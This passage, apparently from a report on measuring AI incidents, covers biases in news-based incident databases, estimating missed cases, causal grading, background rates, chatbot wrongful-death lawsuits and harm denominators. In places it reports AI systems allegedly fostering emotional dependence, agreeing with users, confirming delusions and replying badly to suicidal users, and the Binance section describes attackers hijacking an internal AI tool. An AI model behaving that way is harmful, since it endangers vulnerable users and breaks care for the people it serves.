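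The OECD's choice of articles may add to the unevenness. Its software describes each event using three articles from different outlets, chosen by how highly each outlet ranks in its own country. This should produce better summaries than choosing at random, but it may leave out the most detailed report if that comes from a local paper, and use a two-paragraph report from a national paper instead.

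Ledford's study of labour is the most detailed test of coverage by subject. The OECD monitor classed 35% of the incidents affecting American workers as future threats, compared with 25% in the whole database. The worker cases were concentrated in arts and entertainment, where performers and writers were protesting about copyright and the use of their likenesses. Ledford concludes that relying on news risks overrepresenting such sectors. This is reasonable, but the study had no independent count of harm in each sector, so it couldn't measure any bias.

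Labour cases were harder to find in the AI Incident Database because it had no filter for workers. Ledford searched for words such as "hiring" and "workplace", then read the results and judged 57 incidents to be about labour. Only 11 of the 33 incidents that matched "compensation" were about labour, since many of the others concerned payments to consumers. All six that matched "scheduling" were about labour, but that search missed nearly all the other labour incidents. An analyst who relied on one keyword could easily conclude that harms had not occurred when the search had only missed them.

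A company's fame also affects how often it appears in the database. Big AI companies appear most often, but more than a third of incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer, according to Booth. Atherton gives the example of fake-video scams on Facebook and Instagram. Reporters name Meta, which owns both platforms, but usually don't learn which tool the scammers used to make the video. A ranking of companies by number of incidents would therefore count well-known platforms and leave out many of the toolmakers.

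Novelty probably also has a large effect on what gets reported. In *AI Incident Collection*, a 2023 Georgetown University paper, Frase and Dixon observe that reports by journalists and other outsiders tend to peak when a subject is new and then drop. Booth found that reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, while those about people's relationships with chatbots rose. Companies may have reduced discrimination, but journalists may also have lost interest in stories about biased hiring tools because they were no longer new.

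The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts reports into 14 themes and describes each theme's share of media coverage as increasing, intermittent or declining. These are trends in media attention, and a theme can lose share just because another has grown faster.

### Estimating what two lists both missed

Researchers can use the overlap between two incomplete lists to estimate how many cases are missing from both. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

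Suppose one database lists 300 incidents for a year and another lists 200, with 60 on both. The first database caught 60 of the 200 incidents on the second list, or 30%. If it caught the same share of all incidents, its 300 entries are 30% of the total, which must be 1,000. The general formula is

N = (A × B) / M

where A and B are the lengths of the two lists, M is the number of cases they share and N is the estimated total. Here it gives 300 × 200 / 60 = 1,000. The two lists contain 440 different incidents between them, so they have missed about 560. Even if the method's assumptions held perfectly, chance alone would leave a range of roughly 800 to 1,200.

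The most important assumption is that a case on the first list is no more likely than any other case to be on the second. Two databases that rely on the same news coverage break this assumption in two ways, and both make the estimate too low.

Neither database can include a harm that no journalist covered. If journalists covered 1,000 incidents and the databases independently included 30% and 20% of them, the lists would have 300 and 200 entries and share 60. Multiplying the list sizes and dividing by the overlap would correctly give 1,000, but only for incidents in the news. If journalists covered a quarter of all incidents, the real total would be 4,000.

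The other error arises when both databases are more likely to list famous incidents. Suppose there were 5,000 incidents, all of them in the news, but only 100 were famous. The first database lists 90 famous incidents and 210 obscure ones, and the second lists 60 famous and 140 obscure. If the selections are independent within each group, the databases will share about 54 famous incidents and six obscure ones. The lists again have 300 and 200 entries with 60 in common, so the formula again gives 1,000, a fifth of the true number. The famous incidents increase the overlap, which makes both databases look much more complete than they are.

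Every case in the MIT tracker comes from the AI Incident Database, so an analyst who treated the two as independent lists would conclude that the database had missed nothing.

Some errors make the estimate too high instead. If the analyst fails to recognise 20 of the 60 shared cases, perhaps because one database identifies them by victim and the other by company, the estimate rises to 1,500. Duplicates also raise it, because they lengthen a list without adding to the overlap. The two lists also have to cover the same period and use the same definition, so the analyst would have to remove the hazards from the OECD's monitor before comparing it with a list of actual harms.

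Lists that draw on different kinds of sources would work better. For the delivery robots in the earlier example, an analyst could compare newspaper stories with hospital records. Serious injuries would still be more likely to appear in both, so it would help to estimate broken bones and bruises separately and add the results. If both lists draw on the same news coverage, the estimate is best treated as a minimum, provided that incidents are matched accurately between the lists.

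### The case for using the news

Atherton argues that news remains one of the best public sources on harm from AI. Other sources have serious gaps. Companies know more about their own systems, but Frase and Dixon point out that they may keep quiet out of self-interest when reporting is voluntary. Legal duties to report mainly cover the most serious events, so they probably wouldn't require a report about a fake video of a politician in Kosovo or about the retired teacher's €3,000.

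Public collections can also catch harms that nobody thought to ask about, because journalists can write about anything, while a government form has to specify in advance what people should report. Frase and Dixon therefore consider reports from outsiders especially likely to reveal new or unexpected harms, though they also find them the messiest kind and the least likely to explain what went wrong. As a result, the databases are much better evidence that a kind of harm exists than of how common it is.

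Readers can also check the entries themselves, which they could not do for most names on the Pentagon's list of former Guantánamo detainees. One entry from November 2026 describes a driverless bus that hit a stone wall in Toyooka, Japan, on the first day of a passenger trial. It reproduces the city's notice, which gives the time, place and number of people on board and reports no injuries. According to the notice, the bus had swerved to avoid a large oncoming vehicle, but the cause of the accident was still unknown.

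## Confirming that AI was involved and that it caused the harm

The city's notice about the Toyooka bus shows that the driverless bus hit a wall, but not that its software made a mistake. A human driver might also have swerved to avoid the large vehicle and hit the wall. Before anyone can count the crash as a harm that AI caused, an investigator has to work out what would probably have happened if a competent person had been driving.

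Fully confirming an AI incident means establishing whether the event happened, whether an AI system was involved, whether the system affected the outcome, and who is responsible (the developer, the deployer, the user or an attacker). People often argue about all four questions at once, although evidence that settles one may not help with the others.

### Evidence for each question

Sometimes even the event is in doubt. In 2023, students at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, reportedly shared AI-generated nude pictures of their classmates. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), a study of the AI Incident Database, notes that police investigated but had recovered no images. Some students and staff had reportedly seen them in private group chats. Their accounts are fairly good evidence that the pictures existed, but without the files, nobody can check which tool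 produced them or whether it was an AI tool.

Logs are usually the best evidence that an AI system was involved. A chatbot company's log can show the exact words on both sides, the time and the version of the model. Outsiders need the company's cooperation or a court order to see it. Users can save their own copies, but a screenshot can be faked or may leave out earlier messages. In the invented case of the retired teacher, there is no log to request, but a forensic analyst could test a recording of the call for signs of synthetic speech, or police could search the fraudster's computer for the cloning tool.

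Replication, giving the same system the same input again, helps show what a system can do. It works well for a delivery robot because engineers can replay the sensor data from a collision through the April and October versions of the software and compare the results. It is less conclusive for chatbots because their replies vary. If 100 reruns produce no harmful reply, the true rate could still be about 3%, or 30,000 harmful replies in every million such conversations. The company may also have withdrawn the version in question, or the reply may have depended on months of earlier conversation.

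Whether the system made a difference is the hardest of the four questions, because the answer depends on what would have happened without it. Engineers can re-create a collision without the faulty software. No such test is possible when a chatbot may have harmed someone, so investigators have to infer the answer from the details of the case or from what happens to similar people who do not use the system.

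Responsibility is partly a legal and moral judgement, so better logs may not resolve it. Contracts, warnings and permission settings show who controlled what, and internal emails may show what a company knew. Court cases can make such documents public. But a complaint contains one side's allegations, and many cases settle before a judge or jury decides anything. A database that cites a lawsuit should therefore record the case's status and update the entry when the case ends.

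### What low and high standards of proof cost

Suppose a database receives 10,000 reports in a year, and AI caused the harm in 500 of them. The editors use a lenient screen that accepts 90% of the genuine cases and wrongly accepts 10% of the rest. They keep 450 genuine cases and 950 false ones, so only 32% of their 1,400 entries are genuine. Although the screen classifies 90% of reports correctly, most of the entries are false because unfounded reports outnumber genuine ones by nineteen to one.

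The lenient total also rises when people send in more unfounded reports. If publicity doubles those reports the next year while AI still causes 500 of the reported harms, the editors will keep 2,350 cases, and their published count will grow by 68% without any increase in harm.

A strict screen might require logs or a forensic report. Suppose it passes half of the genuine cases and only 1% of the rest. The editors now keep 250 genuine cases and 95 false ones, so 72% of their 345 entries are genuine. This list is much better for studying how AI causes harm, but the genuine cases it leaves out are unlikely to be a random half. A company that deletes its logs after a month will look safer under this screen than one that keeps them for years.

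The editors can publish the results of both screens instead of choosing one, as ODNI does with its confirmed and suspected detainees. If every case that passes the strict screen also passes the lenient one, they have 345 confirmed cases and 1,055 suspected ones. Of the suspected cases, 200 (19%) are genuine. A confirmed case is nearly four times as likely to be genuine as a suspected one, and adding the two grades back into a total of 1,400 hides that difference.

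Separate grades also let the editors estimate the true number of cases. They can thoroughly investigate a random sample from each grade by interviewing witnesses and asking companies for records. If they find that 72% of the confirmed sample and 19% of the suspected sample are genuine, they can estimate 0.72 × 345 + 0.19 × 1,055, or about 450 genuine cases. The lenient screen rejected another 50 genuine cases, a number the editors could roughly estimate by sampling the rejected reports.

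It would be better still to grade involvement and causation separately. The evidence that the fourteen-year-old talked with a Character.AI chatbot for months is much stronger than the evidence about what he would have done without it. An editor could mark the AI's involvement as confirmed and its causal role as suspected. A single label for the whole case would either overstate the evidence for causation or understate the evidence for involvement.

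### Grading one case at a time

Drug-safety reviewers have long had to decide whether a drug caused a particular patient's illness. Many use the WHO-UMC system, a six-grade scale from the World Health Organization (WHO) and its drug-monitoring centre in Uppsala, Sweden.

| Grade | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| Certain | The timing is plausible, disease and other drugs cannot explain the event, and it eases as expected when the patient stops the drug. The event is one that doctors can define objectively and, if necessary, it returns when the patient takes the drug again |
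| Probable | The timing is reasonable, other causes are unlikely, and the response to stopping is reasonable |
| Possible | The timing is reasonable, but disease or other drugs could also explain the event |
| Unlikely | The timing makes a link improbable, and other explanations are plausible |
| Conditional | Reviewers need more data before they can decide |
| Unassessable | The information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can supply more |

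These criteria transfer fairly well to some harms from chatbots. For example, a man with no history of mental illness might talk with a chatbot for several hours a day and come to believe that it has chosen him for a secret mission. If the belief faded two weeks after his family took away his phone, a reviewer who found no drug use, illness or recent crisis might call the chatbot a probable cause. The evidence would be stronger if he went back to the chatbot and the belief returned, though it would be unethical to arrange this as a test.

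Deaths are much harder to grade, because nobody can observe whether the person would have recovered after stopping. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that controlled her seizures. A reviewer should be able to check this in the logs. But epilepsy can kill even people who take their medication, so the disease is an obvious competing explanation. On those facts alone, a reviewer would probably choose "possible". Medical records showing that her seizures were under control until she followed the schedule would make "probable" easier to defend.

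Some reviewers prefer a points system. The 1981 Naranjo scale asks ten questions about a suspected drug reaction. A reviewer subtracts one point if another cause could have produced the reaction on its own and adds two if none could. The reviewer adds one point if the reaction got worse with a higher dose. A total of nine or more means "definite", five to eight "probable", one to four "possible", and zero or less "doubtful".

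Scoring a drug reaction question by question lets two reviewers see exactly where they disagree, which a general impression does not. But several of the questions, such as whether a laboratory found the drug in the patient's blood, have no good equivalent for AI. Hours of use might stand in for the dose, though a person may use a chatbot more because they are getting worse. By 2008, researchers had published at least 34 methods for grading drug reactions and had not agreed on the best. Reviewers of AI incidents would probably do better to adapt an existing scale than to wait for a perfect one.

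Anyone counting incidents must also decide how much time can pass between the AI's action and the harm. A crash one second after a car's software makes a wrong turn is easy to connect to the software, but a death three months after someone's last conversation with a chatbot is not. The people keeping the count can set a fixed limit, as US regulators do for driver-assistance software, or let reviewers judge each case.

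### Comparing cases with the background rate

Epidemiologists investigate causation by comparing groups to see whether a harm is more common among people exposed to something than it would have been without the exposure. The rate at which the harm would occur anyway is the background rate. When a product is very widely used, a huge number of its users can suffer the harm by coincidence.

The WHO estimates that about 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or roughly nine in every 100,000. If a chatbot had a billion users whose risk matched the world average, about 90,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. If a tenth of users opened it on any given day, about 9,000 people a year would die by suicide on a day when they had used it. The actual total would depend on users' ages and countries but would still be in the tens of thousands. Finding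 several dozen people who used a chatbot shortly before their deaths is therefore not evidence by itself that the chatbot raises the risk.

A large background rate can also hide a real effect. If the chatbot increased its users' risk of suicide by 1%, it would cause about 900 extra deaths a year. That is far more than anyone has alleged in court, but the increase would be too small to distinguish from the normal year-to-year variation in suicide rates.

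A chatbot may also help some people and harm others. If it prevented 1,800 suicides and caused 900, there would be 900 fewer suicides among its users. The company could truthfully say that its product had saved lives overall, but 900 families would still have lost a relative because of it. A comparison of groups measures only the net effect, so it can't replace examining individual cases.

Comparing users with non-users is not enough either, because people in distress may be more likely to use a chatbot. Suppose one person in ten is at high risk, with three times the suicide rate of everyone else. Suppose also that 60% of high-risk people use the chatbot, compared with 30% of the others. The suicide rate would then be about 22% higher among users than among non-users, even if the chatbot had no effect on suicide. Researchers would have to compare users with non-users who were at similar risk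 before the users started using the chatbot.

A sudden change to the product could provide a fairer test. When OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, Mengesha and colleagues' estimate of undesirable replies to suicidal users fell sharply. If such replies cause many deaths, suicides should have fallen soon afterwards among ChatGPT users relative to other people. To check this, researchers would have to link accounts to death records, which would require OpenAI's help and strict privacy rules.

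In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first group had over a million people and the second over half a million, though the two may overlap. The company warned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure.

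These figures are useful for estimating how many people a bad reply could reach, but they don't measure how many people ChatGPT helped or made worse, since most of these users may have been in distress before they opened it. It would be more informative to measure how users' signs of distress change over the following weeks, broken down by how the chatbot replied.

### The lawsuits over deaths after chatbot use

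American courts ask two questions that resemble these two methods: whether a product can cause this kind of harm at all, and whether it did so in the case at hand. A family suing over a death generally has to persuade a jury on both, but it doesn't have to show that the chatbot was the only cause. In California, it is usually enough that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the death.

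In October 2024, the mother of a fourteen-year-old boy who had used Character.AI filed what her lawyers called the first wrongful-death suit against an AI company. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so there is no verdict on whether the chatbot caused his death. A settlement is weak evidence either way, because a company may pay to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial it expects to win.

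In August 2025 a California couple filed *Raine v. OpenAI*, the best-known case about ChatGPT, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. OpenAI responded in court that November that ChatGPT had not caused his death, that he had misused it in breach of its terms, and that it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Anyone with the logs can check that number, but it doesn't settle whether ChatGPT caused his death. Other replies could still have harmed him, and even finding a harmful reply would not prove that he would have lived without it.

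In January 2026 a judge heard a request to handle *Raine* together with other cases. OpenAI supported the request, while Adam's father and First County Bank, the plaintiff in another case, opposed it, according to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). The judge granted it on 3 February for twelve cases and paused most work on them until a new judge took over. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported thirteen. The thirteenth is probably a case that the judge left out because he had no confirmation of proper notice.

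The number of lawsuits differs from the number of deaths. Of the eight cases in the original request, five were about people who had died and three were from living people who allege that ChatGPT damaged their mental health. One of the four cases added later is about a murder-suicide, so a single case can also involve two deaths. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, notes that only two of the original eight cases involve minors, although much of the public discussion has been about teenagers.

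All eight families and individuals broadly argue that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing, failed to warn people about the risks, and designed it to encourage emotional dependence. They blame features including its memory for intimate details, its human-like manner and its tendency to agree with users. Their lawyers also told the court that chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users". Even with strong evidence for this general claim, each family or individual would still have to prove their own case.

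By 1 December 2026 there were 33 coordinated lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees them. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service. If it is a product, the families can win by showing that a defect caused the harm, without proving that OpenAI was careless. Either way, they would have to show causation. The court does not appear to have decided yet whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths.

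Mathias Habib, a fifteen-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reports his father's statement that the words "eudaimonia", an ancient Greek term for living well, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his sessions with ChatGPT. The family alleges that the chatbot introduced dark philosophical ideas unprompted, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when he spoke of suicide. A full log could confirm these claims about what ChatGPT did. It could also show whether his mood changed before or after the philosophical conversations began, which would be better evidence of cause than the word count, though it would not prove cause.

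The rise from 12 lawsuits to 33 in ten months is a poor measure of how quickly harm is growing. Mathias's family went three months without information from investigators before his father reached American lawyers, and families elsewhere may never find a lawyer. Publicity about the early cases probably led other families to check a relative's chat history.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight suits that state attorneys general also filed, separately but with long identical passages, on 14 October. Florida had sued in June. The eight states' main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, so they might win without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. Adding these suits to the families' cases would mix different claims and might count some harms twice.

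OpenAI could also win some cases for reasons unrelated to causation. A woman has sued it over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. If the judge agrees, OpenAI will not be legally liable, but an incident database would be wrong to delete the case for that reason, because the ruling won't show that the chatbot had no influence on him.

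### The Binance theft

Commentators linked the $6.3 billion theft from Binance in October 2026 to AI before they had evidence of how the thieves had used it. The day after the theft, Sinkewicz (2026), in *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*, reported a warning that it signalled a wave of AI hacking. On 2 November the lawyer Lee Kwang-wook (2026) wrote in a Korean column that nobody had confirmed the thieves used AI, but he thought it very likely because they had broken into one of the world's best exchanges. This is a poor argument, since skilled hackers were stealing large sums long before they had AI tools.

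Binance published its findings on 3 November. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) describes a scheme that began in June and took months. An employee who wanted to install an AI coding tool clicked a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered copy of a different program. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the hackers had learned who worked on its digital wallets. They later used a fake job interview to get malicious software onto another engineer's machine, and in October they hijacked one of Binance's internal AI tools.

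AI therefore has at least two roles in the story. In June, it was only the reason the employee was looking for software, and no AI system did anything wrong. A malicious advertisement for a video player could have worked just as well, so the headline's "because" is too strong. In October, an AI system was part of the attack. Landymore also wonders whether the fake recruiter's personal photos and videos were AI-generated, but has no evidence of this.

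Ori Segal, who runs a company that sells protection against suspicious video calls, thinks only the October step was new. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he explains that the hackers used the internal tool to help reach two more engineers' computers. He says of the other steps that "none of it required a model". This is convincing, because each was a familiar kind of attack. But hackers may use AI for things they could have done without it, such as writing a recruiter's messages, and Segal notes that there is no public information about what the fake employer's profile looked like.

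The evidence that an AI system was involved is therefore strong, although it comes from the victim's own investigation. It is still unclear whether the AI system made a difference. The hackers already controlled an engineer's computer, so they might have reached the other two by another route, perhaps more slowly or with a greater risk of discovery. Binance's access records might help an outside investigator judge this. The thieves are clearly responsible, and Binance may be too, since Segal lists an overly broad permission among the weaknesses they exploited. Nothing published so far suggests that the AI tool's developer did anything wrong.

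Some of the loosest attributions turn a general remark into a claim about one case. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, told Yahoo Finance that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now". *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) presented this as Zhao blaming AI for the breach. He may be right about hacking in general, but an incident database could not use his remark to decide whether AI contributed to a particular hack. He also told the Oxford Union that the industry suffers three or four hacks a day, according to Ingham's *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day* (2026). If editors counted every theft that AI might have made easier, cryptocurrency alone could add more than a thousand entries a year.

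### The November outages

The outages of November 2026 raise the question of how far back people counting AI incidents should trace causes. Between 11 and 17 November, separate failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States. According to the Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (2026), the government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack. Microsoft said its outage did not stem from AI.

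AI may still be indirectly connected to the failures. AI tools have found many flaws in software, organisations are hurrying to fix them, and a hurried fix can break something else. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to this kind of patching, but that claim covers only one of the five failures, and extending it to the other four would require similar evidence.

Judging whether five failures in a week are more than chance requires knowing the background rate. If major outages happened independently at an average of one a week, a week with five or more would come about once every five years. At an average of two a week, such a week would come nearly three times a year. A journalist who counts only outages that close airports will get a lower background rate than one who includes every interruption to a bank's app, and will find the same cluster more surprising.

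Even the NSA case is hard to classify. Under the OECD's definition, an AI system can lead to harm indirectly, so an editor could count the case. But the system that found the flaw apparently worked as intended, and people decided how quickly to apply the fix. Without AI, the flaw might have stayed hidden for years, or a hostile government might have found it first. To be consistent, an editor who records the outage as a harm of AI should also acknowledge that the same tool may have prevented a worse harm, which no incident database would record. The clearest solution is probably a separate category for harms that follow from people's responses to AI, with entries that give the evidence for each link between the AI and the harm.

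### Who responds, and who gets the blame

After an AI system fails, the companies behind it seldom give a public account of what happened. Richards and colleagues studied all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025, and their 4,743 reports. Since 2023, the database's editors had marked 163 reports, across 48 incidents, as containing an official response from a developer or deployer. Richards and colleagues found that about 97% of those reports did not fit the database's own definition of a response. Only five were direct statements that a company had volunteered.

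Many of the others were quotations that journalists or regulators had obtained from a company, and these often blamed someone else. When *Sports Illustrated* was accused of publishing articles by fake, AI-generated authors, its publisher blamed an outside supplier and passed on the supplier's assurance that humans had written the articles. Such statements show what a company is willing to say in public, but an editor should not treat them as findings of fault, because the company has an interest in who is blamed.

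Richards and colleagues found no sign that companies respond more often when everyone knows who they are. The same organisation had both built and deployed the system in about 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a marked response. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, most of them deepfakes, made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of those with a marked response. Since nobody had admitted responsibility in those cases, the reactions came from victims, parents, schools and legislators. The Westfield case alone had 21 reactions.

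These percentages describe the database's labels more reliably than they describe companies. The sample has only 48 incidents, so a few different decisions by the editors would change the figures noticeably, and one persistent contributor can add many reports about a single case. Richards and colleagues also suggest, tentatively, that organisations harmed by AI get better responses than individuals do. Microsoft wrote a blog post after its chatbot Tay abused people on Twitter, but opened an investigation within a month when one of its systems harmed an organisation. Two incidents are too few to show a pattern, but the suggestion is worth testing on a larger set.

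A developer that blames its customers for an AI system's errors may be right. When an algorithm for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, the developer's spokesperson replied that customers could adapt it to their own practice. That would be a fair defence if the hospital had chosen bad settings. An investigator could test this by running the algorithm on the same patients' records with the hospital's settings and then with the developer's recommended ones. If the error rate stayed high under both, the defence would be much weaker.

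## Turning counts into rates

Before an AI incident can appear in a database, someone has to use an AI system, the use has to lead to harm, and news of the harm has to reach the people who compile the database. The number of entries is therefore a product of three factors:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × recording probability

Suppose people have 100 million conversations with a chatbot in one year, one conversation in 100,000 leads to harm, and 2% of the harms get into a database. That makes 1,000 harms and 20 entries. The next year, use doubles, the company's improvements cut harm per conversation by a fifth, and growing press interest raises the share of harms recorded from 2% to 3%. There are now 1,600 harms and 48 entries. The number of entries has risen by 140% (2 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 2.4), although each conversation is safer.

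The count would also have risen by 140% if use had grown by only 20%, harm per conversation had doubled and the recording probability had stayed the same.

To tell these explanations apart, a researcher has to measure at least two of the three factors and can then calculate the third by division. Exposure is the easiest for a company to measure, by counting the conversations in its logs. A researcher could estimate the recording probability by checking what share of the harms in hospital records are also in the database. Measuring harm per conversation directly would take an enormous sample, because if one conversation in 100,000 led to harm, a researcher who followed up 100,000 conversations would expect to find only one case.

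An analyst who wants only the trend can ignore the recording probability if it is the same in both years, because it cancels out. Mengesha and colleagues rely partly on this when they recommend comparing periods instead of trusting any single total. Assuming a constant recording probability is risky for AI, because press interest has changed so much.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate exposure from harm for Americans who seek support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimated that the number of Americans using chatbots each week grew from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They assumed that 0.15% of these people had a relevant conversation each week, a figure from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). This gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then applied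 their estimates of how often ChatGPT replied badly, which gave 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The total rose by about two thirds, but the share of conversations that went badly fell from 60% to 33%.

The direction of this result is more believable than the totals. The estimates of bad replies appear to come largely from tests on difficult conversations, and OpenAI warns that error rates on its tests don't represent ordinary use, so the true number of harmful conversations could be far lower. But OpenAI also estimated that undesirable replies about suicide and self-harm had fallen by 65% in real use, which supports the finding that each conversation became safer.

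### Choosing what to divide by

Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, argues that almost no area of AI has a reliable count of opportunities for harm. He considers medicine the hardest case and suggests three possible denominators: model outputs, recommendations that a clinician responds to, and patient encounters in which an AI system is active.

Suppose a hospital uses software to monitor patients for sepsis, and 20 of those patients suffer serious harm from late treatment in a year. The rate of harm depends heavily on the denominator.

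| Denominator | Number in the year | Rate of harm | Who seems responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk scores the software produces | 2,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | The developer |
| Recommendations that clinicians respond to | 40,000 | 1 in 2,000 | The clinicians, or whoever designed the way they receive advice |
| Patients treated while the software is running | 10,000 | 1 in 500 | The hospital that chose to use it |

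Santoro argues that each denominator implies a different theory of responsibility, and the last column gives one possible version of those theories. The choice of denominator affects whose records people compare. People are more likely to compare developers when they see a rate per score, and hospitals when they see a rate per patient. The choice doesn't establish who was at fault, though, because a bad model could raise all three rates.

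Some denominators are also easy to inflate. If the hospital sets the software to update its scores every fifteen minutes instead of every hour, the rate per score falls by three quarters even though patients are no safer. Counting recommendations avoids this problem, but Santoro notes that most electronic health records do not mark which decisions involved AI. Patient encounters are the easiest to estimate from existing records, but counting them gives an encounter in which AI played a trivial part the same weight as one in which it decided the treatment.

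For chatbots, the main choices of denominator are users, conversations and messages. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania among 0.07% of weekly users but in only 0.01% of messages. The share of users is higher because one worrying message is enough to count a user, even if the rest of that person's messages that week show no such signs. It would also be higher over a month than over a week. A rate per message is useful for checking how the model replies, while a rate per user is more useful for estimating how many people might need help and for assessing a product that keeps them talking for months.

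The choice between counting users and counting messages can change whether one problem looks more common than another. Signs of suicidal planning and of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT each appeared among 0.15% of weekly users. But signs of suicidal thoughts appeared in 0.05% of messages, compared with 0.03% for emotional attachment. Part of that gap may come from the definitions, because the message figure for suicide also includes implicit signs.

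Incidents involving fabricated media can be counted per file made, which draws attention to the companies that build the tools, or per person who sees the files, which draws attention to the platforms that spread them. Santoro points out that nobody keeps a register of files or viewers. Mengesha and colleagues had the same problem with voice-clone fraud, and could classify its trend only by dividing by a broad population of possible victims, not by the number of people fraudsters had targeted. That population barely changes from year to year, so the rate follows almost the same trend as the raw count. For calls like the one to the retired teacher, the useful denominator would be the number of calls, which only the fraudsters know.

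Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants. This figure is a poor measure of exposure because employers do not have to disclose which decisions the AI influenced, and the companies that sell the software do not report how many decisions it handles.

Counting applicants instead of decisions would also reveal a different kind of harm. If the same biased program rejects a woman for all fifty jobs she applies for, it has made fifty bad decisions and shut one person out of work. Those decisions could be spread across fifty employers, each of which made only one mistake. She is harmed because so many employers rely on one product, so an investigation would naturally start with the company that sells it.

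### Whether a rate can show causation

Santoro also argues that even a perfectly measured rate of harm per AI-assisted decision can't show that AI caused the harm. He is right about the hospital, where the measured rate of one in 500 means 20 harms among 10,000 patients. The software halved the harm if the same patients would have suffered 40 such harms without it, but doubled the harm if they would have suffered 10.

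The argument applies less well when someone has already investigated the cause of each case. Suppose engineers trace all twelve of the delivery robots' collisions to software faults. Dividing twelve by the 200,000 deliveries then gives the rate at which the software caused collisions.

Comparing two rates can also show causation if exposure is random. The hospital could turn on the software in randomly chosen wards and compare harm there with harm in the other wards. Santoro says this sort of controlled comparison is missing. The comparison would still need enough patients to distinguish a real effect from luck, and a good way to identify late treatment in wards without the software.

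### The usage data that companies publish

AI companies publish much more about how many people use their products than about how people use them. In July 2026 OpenAI announced more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By November, ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, up 200 million in two months, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with Adam Fry, who leads the consumer product. A count of ChatGPT incidents could therefore have risen by a fifth in two months without any change in safety or reporting.

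Fry also said ChatGPT's users make 1.5 billion images a week. That figure could be a denominator for harmful images made with ChatGPT, but it would be a poor one for deepfakes, because most of the images probably don't show real people. The figure also leaves out images made with other companies' tools.

User totals are particularly weak for studying harm to teenagers because they don't show age. Mengesha and colleagues had to assume that people used other chatbots in much the same way as ChatGPT, partly because Google had not published a comparable figure for suicidal conversations with its chatbot, Gemini. That assumption may be badly wrong for Character.AI, which is popular with teenagers and had about 45 million monthly users in 2025.

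OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of distress are more useful than its user totals, but sensitive to small errors. If its detection software wrongly flagged one ordinary message in 10,000, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.01%, the same as the published rate for psychosis and mania. OpenAI acknowledges that its system must accept some false alarms and that future figures may not be comparable with these. The chatbot's replies are also hard to judge. The clinicians who helped OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable.

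In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. According to Anthropic, about one conversation in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. About one in 6,000 had a severe potential to distort a user's actions. These are rates of risky conversations, not of confirmed harm, because the researchers couldn't see what happened to people afterwards.

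Anthropic also found that risky conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but it couldn't say why. It keeps conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers studied the trend in conversations that users had chosen to rate. The increase may reflect a change in which conversations people rate or in the kinds of advice they seek.

None of these figures would be enough to calculate reliable rates of harm across the industry. Outside researchers would need each company's monthly number of conversations, broken down by model version, country, age group and broad topic. A company that improved its detection software would also have to run the new version on old conversations, as with any change of definition. Keeping old conversations would reduce users' privacy, though a small random sample might be enough. Even with better usage data, researchers would not know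 the recording probability.

### Monitoring AI incidents like epidemics

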